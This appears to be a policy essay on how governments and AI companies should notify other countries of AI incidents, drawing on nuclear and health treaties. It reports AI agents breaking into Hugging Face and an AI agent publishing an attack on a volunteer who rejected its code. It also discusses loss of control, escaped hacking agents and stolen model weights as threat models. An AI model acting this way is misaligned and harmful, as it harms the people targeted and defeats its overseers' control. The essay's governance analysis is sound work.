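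Apart from the EU, no government outside the United States appears to have received a direct notice from OpenAI. The rest of the world learned of the incident from the two companies' websites. That was perhaps enough this time, since Hugging Face's users could replace their tokens wherever they lived. It would not have been enough if the agents had still been uncontained on 16 July, because only OpenAI could have told other governments what to look for and how to stop them.

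### Outsiders check the company's account

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine what the agents had done. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covered the results the day they appeared, along with a list of what OpenAI had still not disclosed.

Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the report says so. This is reassuring about the text, but OpenAI also influenced the scope. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, writes that OpenAI defined the incident period as 7 to 13 July, and the investigators concentrated mostly on those days. The alert that on-call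 staff had set aside came ten days before that period began.

The IAEA's staff at Zaporizhzhia likewise depend on the party they are observing to let them in.

California's lawsuit can proceed without OpenAI's permission. The state alleges that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. That allegation concerns OpenAI's conduct before the break-in, not whom it told afterwards. The case may still reveal more than a report under SB 53 would have, because each side in an American civil case can demand the other's internal documents. SB 53 requires little more than the date of the incident, a short description and the reason it qualifies. But the case will take months or years, and other countries will see only what becomes public.

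### The cryptographic weaknesses of late 2026

Later in the year, OpenAI and Anthropic had dangerous information to disclose even though nothing had gone wrong. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that they had "promptly" reported the weaknesses to the US government, the only government they mentioned, and had consulted it on what to disclose and when.

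None of the laws in the table required this report. The mathematical discovery had not harmed anyone, and no model had deceived its developer. The companies were following a custom among security researchers, who tell the people able to fix a flaw before telling the public.

At least one other government got advance word, but from Washington, not the companies. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on 3 December that his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Whitehouse would not name the affected algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the US National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American government communications and intercepts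 foreign ones.

Everyone else received the public warning. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of sensitive US government networks to move at once to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA and two other US agencies also said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that British and Australian agencies joined the call. Germany's information security office also recommended a quick switch, but it could have done so based on the American notice alone.

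At least one private company knew more than most governments. YAC News' *NSA tells national security system operators to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately* (2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the American internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his firm had been "briefed on something" and that it was "a big deal". Cloudflare handles a large share of the world's web traffic, so it needed to know, and so did operators of comparable networks elsewhere.

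### Reasons to tell fewer people, and more

Secrecy is easier to justify for a cryptographic weakness than for a reactor accident. Someone who knows which method is weak knows where to look for the flaw, whereas a radioactive cloud is no more dangerous when more governments know about it. A notice to every state would also reach those most likely to exploit the weakness. The NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Replacing the world's cryptography takes years, and Britain's deadline for its most important systems is the end of 2030.

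People can also follow the advice to adopt the new standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. The strictest control would be to stop looking for weaknesses at all. Both companies continued testing despite an earlier request to stop expanding their encryption research, according to The Brussels Times' *Leading AI companies identify weaknesses in internet safety* (2026).

The best argument for telling more people is that the secret may not last. The companies themselves point out that other countries have laboratories too, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If another country's models find the same weakness next spring, the governments that Washington did not tell will have lost months they could have spent moving their most exposed systems first.

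Vague warnings also cause trouble. Two days before the NSA's notice, Anthropic had published a different, theoretical attack on the new post-quantum standards, and many people confused the two. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a chaotic week in which cryptocurrencies plunged and even security experts struggled to judge the threat. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the security specialist Schneier (2026) was surprised by the advice because the replacement algorithms are all relatively new. Operators who have to replace an older method with a newer one would want to know the reason.

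Other governments may hesitate to trust the NSA's warning. In 2014 the US standards institute withdrew a random number generator that the NSA had promoted, after leaked documents suggested that the agency had built in a way to break it. There is less reason for suspicion this time, because an agency that planned to exploit the weakness would be unlikely to urge everyone to stop using the affected methods.

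Publishing an attack openly has worked when nobody depended on the method attacked. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), welcomed the timing because the world is now choosing new methods and public attacks show which ones deserve trust.

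The Convention's division between notification and follow-up information suggests a compromise. Every government could learn at once that a weakness exists, roughly which systems it affects and what to do, while only the few people who need the method to build defences would receive it. The notice of 2 December came fairly close to this compromise, but the American agencies did not name the algorithms affected. The companies are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so other governments cannot tell how long the US government knew before it told the British government, or how much longer it waited before telling them.

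## Proposals for cross-border notice of AI incidents

The British government heard about the cryptographic weaknesses early because the US government chose to tell it. Researchers have begun to design rules that would require such notice. The most detailed proposal is *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026), by Gomez, Harré and colleagues at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and The Future Society, a policy nonprofit. An earlier version was titled *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, and a plain summary by Gomez and Machado, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, still refers to the paper by that title. The team wrote the current version for a workshop at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference. Both versions use the same eight criteria.

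### Eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues sort incidents into three groups. Incidents that need international co-ordination are "escalate", those that other countries should know about but need not act on together are "alert", and the rest are "discard". The team compared the rules for epidemics, nuclear accidents, aviation, banking and other fields, listed 27 possible criteria and kept eight, which an assessor goes through in order.

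| Criterion | Question | Result if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did AI help to cause the incident? | Continue (if no, discard) |
| 2 | Do existing laws exempt the field, such as military use? | Discard |
| 3 | Has an AI given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, has a dangerous model's file escaped, or has the developer lost control of a system? | Escalate at once |
| 4 | Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? | Add up the harm of the whole group |
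| 5 | Has harm of a recognised kind reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Escalate |
| 6 | Must other countries help to contain the spread? | Escalate |
| 7 | Will permanent damage in one country have effects in others? | Escalate |
| 8 | Was it a near miss that could have been severe and could happen elsewhere? | Alert |

Criterion 4 covers harms that look small individually. Incidents count as a group if they share a technical cause and happen within about 30 days of each other, or up to 90 days if the link is similar behaviour in different companies' models. The idea comes from an EU law for banks, under which several small computer failures with one cause can add up to a major incident.

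Gomez and colleagues also cite the 1986 Convention for the idea that an accident's potential to cross a border can trigger a warning regardless of its severity at home. But they describe the trigger as covering any accident whose radiological consequences could cross a border, which omits the fourth test in Article 1, radiological safety significance.

The proposal's own criterion 6 has the same gap. In the full flowchart, confirmed harm in two countries is enough to escalate an incident, even if the harm is slight. If a chatbot's bad recipe gave one person in France and one in Spain an upset stomach, an assessor applying the criterion literally would call for international co-ordination. Almost any fault in a product with users worldwide would qualify. The Convention's fourth test is vague, but it excludes trivial cases.

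### Ten incidents

The team then ran ten real incidents through the criteria and varied the facts of each to see when the result would change.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| A Chinese-linked group uses Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok make sexualised images of real people, at up to 6,700 an hour | Escalate |
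| Around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors such as signs of psychosis or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funds an influence campaign with AI-written news | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network of more than 280 websites plants disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, leaves 1.5 million access tokens exposed | Alert |
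| An AI agent publishes an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian police stop an alleged ricin plot with no confirmed use of AI | Discard |
| The Israeli army reportedly uses AI to choose targets in Gaza | Discard |
| OpenAI's systems flag a user's violent chats, the company does not alert the police, and the user later carries out a school shooting in Canada | Discard |

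Most of the results look sensible, but the paper explains some of them inconsistently. The short version attributes the escalation of the Grok images and the psychological harm to the severity threshold in criterion 5. In the longer discussion, neither reaches level 4 in any single category, and both escalate because of cross-border spread. The paper calls the severity criterion "essentially non-functional" for this kind of harm because the scale measures tangible outcomes and does not capture distress or humiliation well.

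The Israeli case was probably the most severe of the ten. Gomez and colleagues discarded it because existing laws leave out military AI, though they don't propose excluding any fields themselves. They suggest at least recording such cases.

The test also has a limitation that the paper only partly acknowledges. It used ten notable incidents, which could show whether the criteria missed something serious, but not how many false alarms they would raise in an ordinary week. The IAEA's emergency centre learns of about 200 events a year, nearly all minor. A fair test would include a few hundred routine AI failures, judged by people who had not designed the criteria.

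### Triggers that wait for harm

The central finding of Gomez and colleagues is that escalation rules work only with agreed definitions of incidents and harms, and with data that reach whoever has to decide. Without both, even a carefully worded rule will miss incidents. The paper also identifies four design patterns that make current laws miss incidents, including triggers that require proven harm. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act mostly require companies to report only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, a company has to report the theft of a model only if it results in death or injury. But the company will rarely see what the thief does next, and the people harmed will rarely know that a theft was the cause. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry". Developers hold almost all the early evidence and have the least reason to report it.

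They would therefore escalate before any harm occurs if there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its result. The Convention similarly requires only that a release be "likely" and that its effect abroad be possible. An Article 1 that required proof of injury would not have helped in April 1986, because thyroid cancers take years to appear.

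The argument is persuasive for thefts and for loss of control. It is harder to apply to the Canadian case, which the paper uses as an illustration. That case fails the first question in the paper's own criteria, because AI had not caused the attack. A rule that covered it would require companies to report threatening conversations, which raises questions more about privacy and policing than about cross-border notice.

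Some harms are also ongoing, with no single event to report. Psychological harm among chatbot users occurs every week in every country, so it would either always meet a cross-border trigger or never meet one. Gomez and colleagues suggest treating such harms the way banks monitor fraud, by agreeing on a normal level and reporting when the figure rises well above it. That seems right, but nobody has agreed on the normal level, and OpenAI and Anthropic measure different things.

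### Other proposals

The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) summarises a closed meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries in London in December 2025. The experts had no single plan, but ideas with notable support included secure channels for incidents that affect several countries, and national systems that can exchange reports without having identical rules. They cited the compulsory drills in nuclear safety, whereas many AI companies have never tested their emergency plans. This support for the eight criteria is only partly independent, because one of the paper's authors works at The Future Society.

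Scientists from China and Western countries, meeting in Venice in September 2024, called for emergency preparedness agreements under which national AI safety authorities would commit to registering models, reporting incidents and planning for crises together. That year the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a framework convention, which would set out general aims and leave the binding details to later protocols. Governments took this approach to protecting the ozone layer, agreeing on a general convention in 1985 and on limits two years later. The 1986 drafters instead settled the details of one narrow duty within months.

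A hotline is simpler than a notification treaty because two rivals can open one without agreeing on what counts as an incident. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and an American-Chinese line for AI emergencies would follow that model. However, the other 190 or so countries would not be on it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* describes a framework of "indications and warning" for loss of control over AI, which could help a government decide when to call. Intelligence analysts use similar lists of signs to spot preparations for an attack.

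The most drastic proposal is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would ban training AI models with more than 10²⁴ calculations, a limit well below what leading models used in 2023. States would have to report any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations to a new international agency before it began, so notice would come before any incident. The draft is based on arms control agreements, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its authors call it illustrative and say that they are not policymakers or well versed in international law.

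### What the Health Regulations do differently

The closest working alternative to the Convention is the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which date from 2005 and bind 196 states. A state must always report smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS and any new type of human influenza. For any other event, its officials assess whether it is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread to other countries, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours, even if it does not know the cause.

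| Question | 1986 Convention | Health Regulations | AI reporting laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report? | States | States | Companies |
| What triggers the duty? | A release that could matter to another state's radiological safety | Four listed diseases, or two yes answers | Mostly harm that has already happened |
| What is the deadline? | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after assessment | 24 hours to 15 days where the rules give a number |
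| Must a country report a danger it detects abroad? | No | Yes, as far as practicable | No |
| Can an international body ask about unreported events? | It can, but no state has to answer | Yes, and the state must reply | There is no such body |

The list means nobody has to argue about whether the worst known diseases are significant, and the questions cover new diseases. Officials also have less room for excuses when they have to answer "is it unusual?" than when they have to define "radiological safety significance".

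But the Regulations did not lead the Chinese government to volunteer a prompt first warning of Covid-19. As at Fukushima, the international body made the first contact. The WHO's office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the Wuhan health commission's website on 31 December 2019. The WHO used its right to ask the government for details the next day and received an answer on 3 January, a better result than European regulators got over Mayak.

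### A stolen model

A hypothetical theft shows how the two kinds of trigger would work for AI. A company discovers that somebody has copied the weights of its best model to a server in another country. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model without the company. The file holds 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, so copying it at 1 billion bits a second took about two and a quarter hours. Thirteen of Nvidia's H100 chips have enough memory to hold it, fewer than the 16 that the *If Anyone Builds It* draft would leave unmonitored. The company's tests had shown that the model greatly helps hackers once someone removes its safeguards. So far, nobody seems to have used the copy.

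An AI treaty that followed the wording of Article 1 would require a state to notify others of any accident in a listed AI activity from which a model escapes or is likely to escape, if the escape crosses or may cross a border and could be of safety significance for another state. If a thief took a model from a listed activity and sent it abroad, the safety significance would depend on what the thief could and would do with the model. A cautious government would notify others immediately, but one embarrassed by the theft could delay by arguing that the thief probably lacks the skill to use the model, or that a theft is not an "accident".

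If the treaty had a fixed list like criterion 3, one item could be the escape of a model's weights where this would significantly increase the risk of misuse, unless the company has confirmed that it has contained the copy. The state would then have to notify, and no one would have to predict what the thief will do. Someone would still have to judge whether the increase in risk is significant, but the company and its regulator could do that months earlier, when they test the model. Nuclear operators gain time in the same way by agreeing in advance which instrument readings mean a general emergency.

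Small changes to the story show where each trigger fails.

| Variation | Worded like Article 1 | Fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| The theft as described | Probably notify, but the state can argue | Notify |
| The stolen model is old and weaker than free ones | No duty | No duty, but a list that said "any theft" would require notice |
| Police seize the only copy within the hour | Arguable | No duty, though the near miss deserves an alert under criterion 8 |
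| The intruder secretly alters the weights instead, and hospitals abroad use the altered model | Notify | No duty, because the list covers only copying |

The last row is the strongest argument against relying on a list alone. Drafters can list only the events they think of, and AI incidents are new enough that many will surprise them. A list followed by questions, as in the Health Regulations, would cover all four variations reasonably well. The altered model would count as serious, unusual and able to spread, so three of the answers would be yes.

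### Who would owe the warning

An AI treaty would probably need to require notice from both states, as the Convention does, and companies, as today's AI laws do. Only a government can order hospitals to disconnect a system or send a classified message to an ally. It can also report an incident that a company would rather not disclose. But a government knows only what the company tells it, as Spain found at Algeciras.

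The United States is the most important country for such a treaty and one of the hardest to include. Its reporting laws are state laws, in California, New York and Illinois, and states cannot join treaties. Unless Congress passed a federal reporting law, the federal government would depend on California to forward the reports it received.

Jurisdiction is another problem. As The Future Society points out, an incident in one country may involve a model from a second country that runs on computers in a third. The split between Ukraine and Russia at Zaporizhzhia suggests a fairly simple answer: put the duty on every state with jurisdiction or control, and accept that two may send the same warning. That would not work for a model that anyone can download, because its developer no longer controls the copies and may learn about an incident from news reports.

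### Detecting what nobody reports

Other countries can detect a nuclear release when radioactive material drifts onto their air filters. Laboratories traced ruthenium-106 to the southern Urals this way, although Russia never admitted a release. The theft of an AI model cannot be detected like this, because the original file stays where it was and no instrument abroad registers the copy. Victims of an attack can see the damage but not always who caused it. Hugging Face, for example, could not tell whose agents had broken in.

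Gomez and colleagues note that a French government agency, journalists and an independent audit of chatbots exposed the Russian campaigns in their test, while three of the four linked incidents left no meaningful signal in any AI developer's systems. Detection by outsiders is slow, however, and favours countries with large intelligence services. Public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on press reports in English.

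The difference that most weakens the case for copying the Convention is that other countries may not be able to detect an AI incident themselves. The Convention has no penalties for failing to notify, but other countries are likely to detect a large nuclear release, which partly makes up for this. A legal duty to notify arguably matters more for AI, because an incident might otherwise never become known. However, if outsiders cannot check compliance, the duty depends on the goodwill of those it binds.

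As a partial remedy, an AI treaty could require the victim's country to share its evidence. The Health Regulations require this, but the 1986 drafters decided against it. A treaty could also protect employees who report what their company conceals. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft would offer them and their families asylum.

### Who passes the message on, and to whom

The 1986 convention gave the job of relaying accident notices to the IAEA, which had existed for 29 years. AI has no equivalent body, and the nearest candidate is the network of national AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have technical staff and already know one another. According to the experts in London, companies voluntarily let the institutes test unreleased models because the institutes do not punish them. Relaying notices would endanger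 that trust less than enforcing rules would. A list of contacts who can be reached day and night would cost little and would not need a treaty.

It is harder to decide who should receive the message. Under the Convention, the IAEA passes a notification to every party, which could be risky for AI. In the hypothetical theft, the government of the country with the server may have ordered the theft. If every state were notified, that government would learn that the company had detected the theft, perhaps before investigators had traced the copy. This risk is the best argument for a hotline between allies, or for a relay that can leave out a suspected state.

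Governments might use such an exception whenever a notice was embarrassing. A treaty could limit it by letting a state withhold a notice from a suspect for, say, 72 hours while requiring it to tell everyone else at once. Countries uninvolved in the theft need to know early because their banks and hospitals may be the thief's first targets.

The London experts also discussed trusted intermediaries, modelled on the centres through which companies share news of cyberattacks. These would collect reports and pass them on without names, so companies would probably speak more freely and everyone could learn from near misses. But a hospital reading an anonymous report would not know which system to disconnect, so the intermediaries could only supplement an emergency notice.

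### Military systems

The 1986 compromise covered military reactors and left nuclear weapons to voluntary notice. Copying it would make an AI treaty much easier to sign, since the governments that refused in 1986 to report weapons accidents now have leading military AI programmes. India's complaint from 1986 would apply again, because the exemption would favour the countries with the most dangerous systems. The exemption might also be wider than the nuclear one, because an army and a software company may use the same model, while a reactor is clearly distinct from a warhead.

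In 1971, however, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Silence after such an accident could look like an attack, so they accepted a duty to each other that the United States refused to accept toward all countries in 1986. The same reasoning applies to a military hacking agent that escapes and starts breaking into another country's power grid. The government that lost control of it would have a strong reason to notify the other country before that country mistook the intrusion for an attack. Military notice of AI incidents therefore seems more likely to begin between rivals than in a treaty open to all countries.

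### Penalties

The Convention has no penalties, while the *If Anyone Builds It* draft would let members impose sanctions and, as a last resort, destroy AI hardware by force. The draft would also require a state accused of a breach to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days, compared with a year of talks under the Convention. Inspectors could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours if a majority of a 15-member council agreed.

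Inspections make more sense for AI than for nuclear accidents, because foreign instruments will not detect an unreported AI incident. But governments that would not let the International Court of Justice rule on late notification are unlikely to accept military strikes on their data centres. Such measures are also unnecessary for a duty to report incidents if national regulators can fine the companies that hold the facts. The treaty would then only have to make governments forward the reports they receive. Fines would not, however, stop a government from protecting its own leading company.

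The London experts thought that punishment discourages disclosure, that compulsory schemes attract reports written only to satisfy the rule, and that voluntary schemes miss serious harm. Aviation partly avoids the first problem by separating learning from blame. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent future accidents. An AI law could apply the same principle by fining companies that hide a theft and barring regulators from using a company's prompt report as evidence against it.
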